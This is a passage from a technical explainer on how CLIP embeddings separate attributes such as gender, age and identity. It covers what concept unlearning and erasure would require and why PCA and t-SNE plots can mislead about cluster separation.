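# Geometric separation of attributes in CLIP embeddings and its use for concept unlearning

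## Background: how CLIP represents images, and what separation and removal mean

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model OpenAI released in 2021, represents images and text as points in a shared space and places a photograph near sentences that describe it. A program can then label the photograph by finding the nearest of several sentences. Because the points are lists of numbers, researchers can measure whether photographs of women lie apart from photographs of men, or whether all the photographs of one person lie together. They can also test whether it is possible to delete one such distinction without changing the rest.

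### From pictures and captions to points

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied each one. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same length, which is 512 numbers in the ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 versions and 768 in the larger ViT-L/14.

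CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Each batch contains about a billion possible pairings of an image with a text, of which only 32,768 are real. The training objective raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of all the others. It has no term for gender or identity, and none that would push different attributes into different directions, so any separation between them is a by-product of matching images with captions.

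CLIP measures the similarity of two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. It scales every embedding to length one, so the cosine is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Take one photograph of a face and two prompts, "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". Suppose that the face has a cosine similarity of 0.26 with the "woman" prompt and 0.23 with the "man" prompt. CLIP multiplies both by a factor that it learned in training and that Radford and colleagues capped at 100. At the cap, the scores are 26 and 23. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

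$$\frac{e^{26}}{e^{26}+e^{23}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-3}} \approx 0.95$$

The output is "woman", with 95% probability. This is zero-shot classification, because no one has trained the model on labelled faces. A new pair of prompts would make a new classifier. Both cosines are low, as expected from the modality gap (image and text embeddings lie in separate parts of the space), but only their difference affects the probabilities.

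Subtracting the "man" embedding from the "woman" embedding gives a single direction, and the label depends only on which way the image points along it. Zero-shot classification therefore uses only one direction in the 512-dimensional embedding space. A classifier trained on labelled image embeddings can use any direction. On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, such a classifier beat the prompts by 10 to 25 percentage points, so the embeddings contain a good deal of information that zero-shot classification does not use.

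### Four meanings of "separable"

The word "separable" can mean at least four things about these points. The loosest is that the groups form visible clusters, with women in one region, men in another and a gap between. The second is that a linear classifier, which draws a flat boundary through the space, can tell the groups apart. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on fixed embeddings. The third is that the groups differ only along a few directions, called the concept subspace, and not along the several hundred others. The most demanding is that these directions are orthogonal (at right angles) to those of other attributes, so that changing gender does not change the position along the age direction.

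None of these guarantees the next, and small examples are enough to show it.

If group A lies at the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and group B at (0, 1) and (0, −1), the points form four clusters, each containing only one group. But no straight line has all of A on one side and all of B on the other, because both groups have their midpoint at the origin.

In a three-dimensional example with three age groups, young women sit at (1, 0, 0) and young men at (−1, 0, 0). Middle-aged women and men sit at +1 and −1 on the second axis, and old women and men at +1 and −1 on the third. The three coordinates sum to 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a linear classifier can separate them perfectly using only the direction (1, 1, 1). Deleting that direction, an operation called projection, does not remove gender, because women and men differ along a different axis in each age group, and these differences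 together span all three dimensions. After the projection, the six groups form the corners of a hexagon, with women and men alternating, and a classifier with a curved boundary can still tell them apart.

In the final example, gender varies along (1, 0) and age along (0.6, 0.8). Each attribute has a single direction, but the cosine between the two directions is 0.6. Deleting the gender direction erases gender and also shrinks the distance between young and old from 1 to 0.8.

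Two groups can be linearly separable without forming visible clusters. For example, if the embeddings of women and men differ by a tenth of a unit on one coordinate and vary widely on the others, a plot may show a single shapeless cloud even though a linear probe makes no errors.

### Three aims of removal

Privacy is one reason to remove a distinction. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Researchers often take it to cover models trained on that data, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this is still debated. Fairness is another reason, since a system that cannot tell groups of people apart would seem unable to treat them differently. In *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) cite studies in which commercial gender classifiers all did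 better on men and on lighter faces.

What counts as removal depends on the aim. The easiest aim to achieve is for the model to stop naming the concept, which can be tested by rerunning zero-shot classification and counting how often the old label comes up. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) gave CLIP four prompts that combined age and gender, then replaced the embedding of "a photo of a young woman" with zeros. A zero vector has a similarity of zero to every image, so any prompt with a positive similarity scores higher. Accuracy on young women fell from 98.76% to 0% in ViT-B/32, even though the image embeddings had not changed.

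Concept erasure has the harder aim of removing the concept's information from the embedding. The test is to train new classifiers on the altered embeddings, with correct labels, and check whether any of them does better than guessing. Linear probes alone are not enough, as the hexagon example shows.

Removals that pass the naming test often look much weaker when the model's inner layers are tested. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, applied 12 methods to image classifiers and tried to restore the lost class from the inner layers. One method, which retrains the model with random labels, had reduced accuracy on birds to 0%, but restoration raised it to 100%. With another method, which resets whole layers, accuracy stayed at 0%. This test can overstate how much information survived removal. Jang and colleagues took the values of class-specific features from the original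 model and pushed the altered model's values towards and well past them, so part of the recovery shows only that the later layers can still use such information when it is supplied. Training a new classifier on the altered model's own embeddings gives cleaner evidence. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a small output, a readout that can still be recovered and a weakened internal contribution.

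The remaining aim is for the model to behave as if its training had never included the concept. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this. Their definition assumes a training set $D$ and a precisely specified forget set $F$ within it. The altered model must be indistinguishable, exactly or within a stated tolerance, from one trained from scratch on $D$ without $F$. The test is to train that second model and compare the two.

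Retraining CLIP from scratch without the forget set is close to impossible. OpenAI has not published the training data, and the largest Vision Transformer version took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors. *Unlearning the Noisy Correspondence Makes CLIP More Robust* (2025) treats such retraining as the ideal but uses an approximation. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) instead uses a CLIP trained from scratch on ImageNet, a much smaller collection, once in full and once without certain classes. Unlearning those classes from the full version had a similar effect to leaving them out. That result is encouraging for classes such as dogs, but it is weak evidence about gender, where the forget set is hard even to specify and would include nearly every photograph with a person in it. Bogen and colleagues use the example of Spiderman to make the general point that one can drop particular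 pictures from a dataset, but not a pattern that the model has learned across many of them.

The retraining standard does not include the other two aims. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, trained image classifiers without certain classes and then fitted linear probes to their features. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the probe recognised the missing classes 75.50% of the time, against 4.61% with the features of an untrained network. The probe recognised them better when the model was more accurate, because features that separate the remaining classes well also separate classes absent from training.

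If a good retrained model still carries the concept, then an embedding that no longer carries it is unlike anything retraining would produce, so a method cannot fully meet both standards. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) shows plots of a retrained model in which the missing class merges into a similar one. This is compatible with the retrained model still carrying the concept, because groups that merge in a plot can still be linearly separable.

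Each of these aims also requires leaving everything else intact. Replacing all embeddings with the same vector, for example, would erase all information about gender, but also all other information. Researchers therefore measure performance on both the forget set and a retain set (the classes, groups or people whose treatment should not change). "Concept unlearning" is a looser term for any change to a model after which it no longer recognises or uses a concept but keeps its other abilities.

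### Why gender and identity are different problems

In the datasets that researchers use, gender is a label with two values and thousands of examples of each, so the difference between the two group averages is a single direction. Identity has as many values as there are people. The differences among the average embeddings of $K$ people can span up to $K-1$ directions, and with several thousand people that limit far exceeds the 512 dimensions of the embedding space. Deleting every direction in which people differ could therefore leave nothing. Forgetting one person is a much smaller task than removing identity altogether, and only the former resembles removing gender.

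A method can also be tested on people who were not in the data used to fit it. For gender, this is good practice because the probe then has to detect gender and cannot rely on features of individuals it was trained on. For identity, it changes the task. A classifier over a fixed list of names has no label for a new person, so one must either compare pairs of photographs or train a new classifier on a few photographs of that person.

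Zakharov (2025), in *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, points out that a face-recognition model places photographs of the same person close together even if that person was not in its training data. Removing someone's pictures from the training data would therefore not prevent the model from grouping them. Under his geometric criterion, two photographs of a forgotten person should be less similar to each other than to photographs of other people. Existing methods that he adapted to face recognition lowered classification accuracy for the forgotten people but left their clusters largely intact.

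CLIP can also match names to faces. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP models up to 30 photographs of a person and 1,000 candidate names. They concluded that the person was in the training data if the model chose the right name for most of the photographs under at least one wording of the prompt. For models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs, this test identified more than 69% of the people in the collection, with no false positives. However, only eight of the 152 test subjects were absent from the collection, so the lack of false positives is weak evidence. A controlled experiment on a smaller dataset, with 100 people included and 100 left out, is more convincing. It identified more than 95% of those included, with a false-positive rate below 1.8%. Even if a model loses a person's name, it may still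 group their photographs together.

Most of the images for such tests come from three face datasets. CelebA, introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014), has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, with 40 yes/no labels per photograph (MMLAB, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*). FairFace has 108,501 photographs, which Kärkkäinen and Joo balanced across seven race groups and labelled for race, gender and age. *VGGFace2* (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2017) presents a dataset of the same name, built for identifying people, with 3.31 million photographs of 9,131 people, 500 of whom appear only in the test set.

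The gender labels in CelebA and FairFace record what annotators perceived in a photograph, which may not match how the person identifies. For FairFace, three crowd workers judged each face, and the label was the gender that at least two of them chose. A professional labelling company labelled CelebA, and no description of its procedure exists. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people relabel 1,000 CelebA images, and the two disagreed on "Male" for 23 of them. "Male" is among the more reliable CelebA labels (the two disagreed on "High Cheekbones" for 512 images), but at this rate of disagreement, a difference of one or two percentage points between gender classifiers on CelebA may be due to label noise.

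Gender and age are also correlated in CelebA. By Haruna and colleagues' counts, about 68% of the young faces in the test set are labeled female, compared with 40% of the old ones. A gender direction estimated from these photographs without correcting for this correlation is likely to contain some age information, regardless of CLIP's own geometry.

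## Theory and controlled images: when attributes take separate directions

Gender and age are correlated in CelebA because some combinations of the two are more common than others in its photographs of celebrities. Controlled images can avoid such correlations, because a program can draw every shape in every colour and position equally often. Researchers have used these images to test whether each attribute has its own direction in CLIP's embeddings. The idea behind the tests came from work on captions.

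### One vector per attribute value

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, treated an embedding as a sum of parts. Take the six captions that combine "red", "blue" or "green" with "bike" or "house". If $z$ is the embedding of a caption, the approximation is

$$z_{\text{colour, object}} \approx u_0 + u_{\text{colour}} + u_{\text{object}}$$

The shared vector $u_0$ is the average of all six embeddings. The vector for red is the average of the two red captions' embeddings minus $u_0$, and the other vectors are computed the same way. Trager and colleagues proved that no other additive set of vectors lies closer to the original embeddings in total squared distance. But the averages must weight the objects equally for every colour. If most red things were bikes, the vector for red would contain some of the vector for bike, which is the same problem as in CelebA.

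When the approximation is exact, changing red to blue moves the embedding by the same vector whether the object is a bike or a house. The embeddings of the four captions then form a parallelogram. Additivity is restrictive because six additive embeddings span at most four dimensions, rather than the six that arbitrary embeddings can span.

Trager and colleagues trace these parallelograms to CLIP's softmax, whose exponentials turn sums of vectors into products of probabilities. If the image embeddings span the whole space, text embeddings are additive exactly when the model treats the colour and the object in the caption as independent for any given image. For a photograph of a red bike, learning that the caption contains "bike" would then not change the odds of "red". This condition is plausible for most colours and objects, but it may fail for "green house", which can also suggest a greenhouse.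 When Trager and colleagues added the separate vectors for "green" and "house" and fed the sum into an image generator, it drew green-coloured houses.

Most of their evidence concerns text embeddings. On MIT-States, a dataset of objects in different states, they replaced 28,175 prompts, one for each adjective-noun pair, with 360 vectors. Accuracy on pairs rose from 7.7% to 11.5%, but on a dataset of shoes it fell from 12.4% to 10.8%.

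They also classified hair in CelebA as blond or dark. With ordinary prompts, accuracy was 87.6% on average but only 72.8% for the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender. Averaging each hair prompt over its male and female versions lowered the average to 85.5% but raised the worst case to 83.9%. This is a large gain in fairness for very little work, but it changes only the prompts and leaves the image embeddings as they were.

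### Three requirements that force separate directions

Embeddings can be additive even if the vectors for gender and age are not at right angles. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) derives both additivity and right angles from requirements on how classifiers should behave.

Their setting has $k$ attributes with $n$ values each, which makes $n^k$ combinations, and one embedding for every combination. The encoder is fixed. A linear classifier for each attribute learns from some of the combinations and must then handle all of them. Uselis and colleagues set three requirements:

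- **Divisibility:** for every combination, some region of the space must exist that the classifiers would label with that combination.
- **Transferability:** classifiers trained on any permitted training set must label every combination correctly, including those they have not seen.
- **Stability:** any two permitted training sets must produce classifiers that give the same probabilities for every image.

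The theorem covers attributes with two values and two kinds of permitted training set. One kind is any set of $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, just over half of the total. The other has only $k+1$ members: a starting combination and $k$ others that each differ from it in a single attribute. If the three requirements hold, then every embedding is a sum of one vector per attribute,

$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}$$

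and the differences $u_{i,1}-u_{i,0}$ and $u_{j,1}-u_{j,0}$ are orthogonal for any two attributes $i$ and $j$.

The proof is easiest to follow with two attributes, gender and glasses, and a small training set containing a woman without glasses, a woman with glasses and a man without glasses. Gradient descent on the usual classification loss is known to approach the maximum-margin boundary, which is the flat boundary farthest from the nearest points on both sides. The classifier's scores can be scaled so that the nearest points get +1 on one side and −1 on the other.

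The man is the only member of his class, so he is the nearest point to the boundary on his side and scores exactly −1. Each of the four combinations is the only member of its gender in some permitted training set, and by stability the gender classifier is the same in all of these sets. Every woman therefore scores +1 and every man −1, with or without glasses.

The maximum-margin boundary is perpendicular to the shortest segment between the two classes. This segment starts at the man without glasses and ends either at the woman without glasses or at a point partway between the two women. To rule out a partway point, the proof compares this training set with one that contains both men and only the woman without glasses. A partway point would make the move from man to woman add some of the glasses attribute in the first set and remove some in the second. But the segment's direction and length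 depend only on the classifier, which the two sets share, so the segment is the same vector in both and can do neither. It must run from the man without glasses to the woman without glasses. For the same reason, this vector also leads from the man with glasses to the woman with glasses, which is additivity.

Putting on glasses does not change the gender classifier's score, so the glasses vector is orthogonal to the direction that the classifier uses, which is the gender vector.

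Conversely, if the embeddings in this setting are additive and orthogonal across attributes, classifiers trained on any permitted set will be correct and stable.

These are strong assumptions. Besides two-valued attributes, linear classifiers and gradient descent, the theorem requires classifiers trained on all permitted training sets to agree exactly, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation. OpenAI trained CLIP's encoder once, on one dataset, with an objective that did not require this agreement. The theorem therefore describes an ideal encoder, and whether CLIP resembles it has to be measured.

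The conclusion does not hold without stability. Uselis and colleagues constructed embeddings in which linear classifiers label every combination correctly, but a sum of attribute vectors accounts for only about a third of the variation. Perfect accuracy from a linear probe therefore does not prove that attributes have separate directions.

They also worked out that $k$ two-valued attributes need at least $k$ dimensions ($d \ge k$). Each attribute adds one flat boundary, which in two dimensions is a line. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, but three attributes have eight combinations, so two dimensions are too few.

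The number of values does not affect this minimum. In principle, a thousand people could sit at a thousand points along one line, and linear classifiers could pick out each of them. Under a stricter condition, where the classifier for each value must give one fixed score to all matching images and another fixed score to all the rest, the space needs at least $1+k(n-1)$ dimensions. Two attributes with 300 values each would need 599 dimensions, more than the 512 of the smaller CLIP models.

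### How close trained models come

Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model with a different training loss) and DINO (an image encoder trained without captions) on three sets of controlled images. dSprites contains simple shapes that vary in six attributes. PUG-Animal contains rendered animals, with 68 characters against 64 backgrounds in three sizes and three textures. MPI3D contains real photographs of objects on a robotic arm, with seven attributes. All three sets include every combination of the chosen values, so simple averages give the vector for each value.

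The first measurement was $R^2$, the share of the variation in the embeddings that the sum of these vectors explains. Before computing it, Uselis and colleagues discarded the parts of the embeddings that linear probes for the attributes did not use. They then rescaled the remaining directions to equal variance, a step called whitening, because one dominant attribute can otherwise produce a high score by itself. They give a toy example in which the embeddings hold no information about the second of two attributes, and whitening lowers $R^2$ from 0.99 to 0.56.

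Trained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and an untrained network between 0.12 and 0.42. The ranges overlap only because the datasets differ; on each dataset, every trained model scored higher than the untrained one. The toy example shows that a score of 0.56 means little without such a baseline. The trained models' scores suggest that roughly half of the relevant variation is additive. The rest is spread thinly over many directions, so adding a few more vectors would not capture it.

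Models with a higher $R^2$ also recognised attributes better in combinations the probes had not seen. This held for training sets containing from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations. This result agrees with the theory, although a better encoder might improve both measures for some other reason.

Uselis and colleagues measured the angles by subtracting the average from each attribute's vectors and computing the absolute cosine between pairs of them. The average similarity was about 0.53 to 0.55 between two values of the same attribute and 0.09 to 0.12 between values of different attributes. In the untrained network, the similarity between values of different attributes was 0.32.

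The contrast within the trained models comes partly from subtracting the average. After that step, the two vectors for a two-valued attribute always point in opposite directions, so their absolute cosine is 1. For three vectors of equal length, it is 0.5. Attributes with few values therefore raise the within-attribute figure regardless of the model. On ImageNet-AO, a set of pictures each labelled with one of 80 adjectives and one of 80 nouns, the CLIP ViT-L/14 figures were 0.14 between adjectives, 0.10 between nouns and 0.07 between adjectives and nouns.

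The better evidence is the fall in cosine from 0.32 in the untrained networks to about 0.1 in the trained ones. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, which is close to a right angle. Unrelated directions would be slightly closer to perpendicular, since two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035.

Attributes also differed in how many directions they occupied. Size in dSprites occupied one, and orientation traced a smooth curve in two. Categorical attributes, such as the animal characters, occupied more. Identity also has many values, so it is likely to occupy more as well.

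### What controlled scenes leave open about people

In PUG-Animal, any animal can appear in front of any background, but a face dataset cannot show the same person with each gender label. The average embedding of the women in a face dataset is a weighted average of each woman's average embedding, and likewise for the men. The difference between the two group averages is therefore a combination of differences between individuals, so the gender direction lies inside the concept subspace of identity. Gender and identity cannot be orthogonal in the way that shape and colour can, whatever the encoder. Removing gender would still leave people distinguishable if people of the same gender differ mostly along directions orthogonal to gender, but tests on sprites and animals do not measure whether they do.

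Gender and age form a grid because datasets contain young and old people of both genders, so a researcher can balance those two labels. But photographs also differ in hairstyle, clothing, make-up, pose and background, which a renderer would control and which are mostly unlabelled in photographs. Any such feature that is more common among the photographed women than the men becomes part of the measured gender direction. A researcher therefore can't infer the cosine between gender and age from the cosine of 0.1 between attributes such as shape and position in rendered images.

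### Images in one cone, text in another

The shared vector $u_0$ is very large in CLIP. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions, then measured the cosine similarity between every pair of photographs and every pair of captions. The average would be near zero if embeddings were spread evenly in all directions. It was 0.47 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.51 for its text encoder, and even the least similar pairs had positive cosines. The embeddings from each encoder therefore lie in a narrow cone, a pattern Liang and colleagues call the cone effect.

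The cone exists before training. In an untrained image network, the embeddings of two inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Liang and colleagues proved that a wide layer with random weights and a common non-linear step is very likely to reduce the angle between two inputs unless they are already close. Different random starting weights give different cones, so CLIP's two encoders place images and texts in separate regions before training. Training on image-caption pairs leaves them apart, and this separation is called the modality gap. In the trained model, the centres of the two groups are 0.82 apart, with all embeddings on a sphere of radius 1.

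Papers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes later experiments that attributed the gap to neither the starting weights nor differences between images and text. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) attributes it to an interaction between the starting weights and the training loss. Poor matches between images and captions also seem to contribute, since *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the gap widened as the matches became less exact.

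For the separation of attributes, the gap's effect matters more than its cause. Adding the same vector to both prompt embeddings does not change the difference between them, and so does not change the zero-shot label, until the program rescales them to length one. The part that all image embeddings share affects the label more directly. If it is not orthogonal to the difference between the "woman" and "man" prompt embeddings, it pushes every photograph towards one label by the same amount. This can make labels wrong even when the image embeddings of women and men are well separated.

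Trager and colleagues suggested treating modality (image or text) as one more additive factor, with one vector for images and its opposite for text. This requires a concept to have the same direction in both modalities, which isn't guaranteed.

For the modality gap between images and texts, *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) distinguishes the distance between centres from separability. One baseline in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) subtracts the average image embedding from all image embeddings and the average text embedding from all text embeddings, which reduces the distance between the centres to zero. The two clouds may still have different shapes, and a classifier with a curved boundary could use that difference to separate them. The same is true of the embeddings of women and men after a method has equalised their averages.

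*The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2025) examines the embeddings before CLIP scales them to length one. The image embeddings in the sample lay at an average distance of 7.59 from their centre, with a standard deviation of only 0.44, so they form a thin shell. The shell is an ellipsoid because some coordinates vary much more than others, and it is tilted because the coordinates are correlated. Captions form a second shell of the same kind. A linear classifier using only two of the 512 coordinates told images from captions with 100% accuracy.

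Neither shell is centred on the origin. The distance from the origin to the centre is 0.94 times the size of the shell for images and 1.03 times for text. These ratios account for the cones. If every embedding is a shared vector of length $\|m\|$ plus a deviation of length $r$, and the deviations are unrelated to one another, then two embeddings have an average cosine of about

$$\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2+r^2}$$

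With Levi and Gilboa's ratios, this is 0.47 for images and 0.51 for text, the same values Liang and colleagues measured. Much of the similarity between unrelated photographs therefore comes from a vector they all share.

Levi and Gilboa argue that the offset helps CLIP handle common scenes, which match many captions. Such scenes can lie close to the direction of the average, where they are fairly similar to everything. Their main statistic, a correlation of 0.9998 between an image's similarity to the average and its average similarity to other images, is close to an algebraic identity and provides little evidence about how common a scene is. The example pictures are more informative, since those near the average show everyday scenes, while those far from it often show distinctive people or objects.

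### Why a high cosine does not mean inseparable

A large shared vector makes raw cosines between groups hard to interpret. Suppose that two groups have the average embeddings $m+a$ and $m-a$, where $m$ is the shared part, with length 1, and $a$ is half the difference between the groups, with length 0.2. Let $m$ and $a$ be orthogonal. The cosine between the averages is

$$\frac{(m+a)\cdot(m-a)}{\|m+a\|\,\|m-a\|} = \frac{1-0.04}{1+0.04} = \frac{0.96}{1.04} \approx 0.92$$

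The groups look almost identical by this measure. But subtracting $m$ from both averages leaves $a$ and $-a$, which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

How well a classifier can separate the groups depends on how widely their members scatter along $a$. If the scatter follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, a boundary halfway between the averages misclassifies about 3 people in 100,000. With a standard deviation of 0.4, it misclassifies about 31% of them. The cosine between the averages is 0.92 in both cases, so a high raw cosine does not show that groups are inseparable, including the demographic groups for which researchers find high cosines.

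The −1 is no better as evidence of separation, because subtracting the midpoint from any two different averages leaves two opposite vectors, even if the original difference was tiny. Testing whether groups are separable requires looking at the individual embeddings.

### Regions or directions

A different account of what remains after centring starts from regions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, subtracted the average, whitened the embeddings and scaled them to length one. They then described the resulting points on a sphere as a mixture of clusters. Each cluster has a centre $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, and the density of an embedding $u$ within it is proportional to

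$$e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot u}$$

so it is highest at the centre and falls off faster when $\kappa$ is large. The fitting procedure alternates between two steps. It first works out how likely each embedding is to belong to each cluster, and then uses those probabilities to update the centres, concentrations and sizes of the clusters. For describing the content of images, Yu and colleagues used 500 clusters.

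They compared the mixture with an earlier model that treats the space as a single bell-shaped cloud. That model tends to rate rare concepts as abnormal because they lie far from the center. Its scores distinguished captions with common concepts from those with rare ones at an AUROC of 0.78, where 0.5 would mean no relation to rarity. The mixture reduced this to 0.58. It was also better at detecting images from outside the reference dataset. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the reference images, the mixture wrongly accepted 48.00% of the outside images, compared with 67.76% for the single-cloud model.

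These results favour many regions over one cloud, but they are also consistent with separate directions. Additive attributes produce regions too, with their centres in a specific arrangement. For example, gender and glasses, with two values each, give four clusters centred at the corners of a parallelogram. The mixture allows the centres to lie anywhere, so its success at detecting unfamiliar images does not show whether they form parallelograms.

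Yu and colleagues themselves used a cluster centre as a direction. They took an image of a cat, removed the part of its embedding along the centre of a cat cluster, and passed the result to an image generator, which drew the scene without the cat. They demonstrated this on selected pictures, and did not test whether a classifier could still find the cat in the altered embedding or how much else had changed.

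A cluster can also combine several attributes. For one photograph, the mixture assigned 61.3% to a cluster with the keywords "teddy, bear, stuffed" and 37.2% to another with "child, young, woman". Deleting the second cluster's direction would probably affect both age and gender.

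## Two-dimensional plots of embeddings, and what they can show

Papers that describe regions for gender or identity in CLIP's embedding space often illustrate them with a scatter plot in which each point is an image, coloured by its label. Each point has only two coordinates, so the plot discards most of the information in the embedding. The conclusions a reader can draw depend on how the plotting method computes those coordinates.

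### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

PCA (principal component analysis) finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it. An image's positions along these two directions are its coordinates in the plot. No other linear method keeps more of the variance in two dimensions, but the amount kept can still be very little. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) plots the 768-dimensional text embeddings of 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, and the first two directions hold only 6.6% of the variance.

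If a straight line separates photographs of women from photographs of men in a PCA plot, a flat boundary separates them in the full embedding space, because each plot coordinate is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. Groups that overlap in the plot may still be separated along a direction it leaves out. This could easily happen with photographs of faces, because PCA plots the directions of greatest variation, and pose, lighting and background may vary more than gender.

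t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) keeps images close to their nearest neighbours and largely ignores longer distances. It begins by turning the distances from each image $i$ into probabilities, which are high for close images and fall off quickly:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

Each image $i$ has its own width $\sigma_i$. The user sets a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours to consider for each image, and the program adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until the probabilities have that perplexity. Probabilities spread evenly over 30 images, for example, have a perplexity of 30. The resulting $\sigma_i$ is smaller for images in crowded regions than for isolated ones. The program then combines the two probabilities for each pair into $P_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of images.

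Next, it places a point $y_i$ in the plane for each image and computes a matching set of values from the distances on the page:

$$Q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

t-SNE moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch $\sum P_{ij}\log(P_{ij}/Q_{ij})$. This sum is large when close neighbours (high $P$) end up far apart on the page (low $Q$). t-SNE also pushes apart points that are not neighbours, but their original distance has almost no effect on how far apart they end up.

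*UMAP* (2018) introduced a faster method that also pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart. According to de Bodt and colleagues, its pull is stronger, which makes clusters more compact.

| | Distance between groups | Size of a group | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Kept only along the two plotted directions | Kept only along the two plotted directions | Real if a straight line fits through it |
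| t-SNE | Not meaningful | Mostly lost, because $\sigma_i$ adapts to crowding | Usually means few neighbours across it, but the width is not meaningful |
| UMAP | Not meaningful | Mostly lost | As for t-SNE, with tighter clusters |

On four datasets, de Bodt and colleagues found that t-SNE kept the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA was among the best at keeping distances. They also point out that t-SNE and UMAP can exaggerate separation. In plots of human genomes, a person with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster even though their genome lies between two. A face that people find hard to label as male or female could likewise appear inside one cluster.

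*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that analysts often interpret the distances between clusters even in plots that do not preserve them.

### Three plots of CLIP embeddings

Haruna and colleagues used t-SNE to plot CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings of CelebA faces, with 500 photographs each of young women, young men, old women and old men. The figure shows the embeddings before and after three attempts to unlearn the concept of young women, and arrows mark how each group's centre moved. The caption does not give the perplexity. If the colours form separate patches, a reader may infer that a face's nearest neighbours mostly share its gender and age label. But they also use the closeness of the young and old women's clusters to explain why the altered model labels young women as old women. The plot cannot support this explanation, because t-SNE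 does not preserve distances between clusters. The cosines they computed in the original embedding space are better evidence.

The arrows are also misleading for two of the three methods. These methods change only the text embeddings, so any movement of the image points in their panels comes from the plotting. The colours in a second row of panels, which mark correct and incorrect labels, can change because of the methods themselves.

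*From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the second example, a two-panel plot of 1,600 VGGFace2 photographs (20 each of 80 people), made with a perplexity of 30 and 1,000 steps. The left panel shows the original CLIP embeddings, and the right shows them after a projection that deletes 192 directions associated with identity. The clusters on the left show that photographs of the same person tend to be neighbours, and their absence on the right suggests that this is much less true after the projection. A classifier could still use directions too weak to affect which photographs are neighbours, so the plot does not show that identity is gone. In the paper's own tests, a trained verifier still matched some photographs of the same person after the projection.

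*CLIPErase* (Yang, Dai et al., 2024) plots images and texts from ten CIFAR-100 classes together, before and after CLIP unlearned "apple". It reports that the distance between the apple images and the apple text grew significantly, while the other classes stayed tightly clustered. The caption gives neither the perplexity nor the number of images. If the apple text has left the cluster of apple images, a reader may infer that the two are no longer close neighbours, but the distance between them on the plot has no meaning. Even that inference is shaky because of the modality gap. CLIP's texts are usually closer to other texts than to any image, so weak similarities determine where a text lands among the images.

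The plot also cannot show whether the model has stopped recognising apples. If the apple images still form their own cluster, their embeddings probably still carry the concept, regardless of how the text embeddings have changed.

### The same picture from strong and weak clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that a t-SNE plot cannot reveal how strongly groups are separated. One of their measures is the silhouette score. For image $i$, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is

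$$s_i=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the silhouette score of the dataset is the average over all images. It is close to 1 for tight, distant groups and close to 0 for groups that barely differ in distance.

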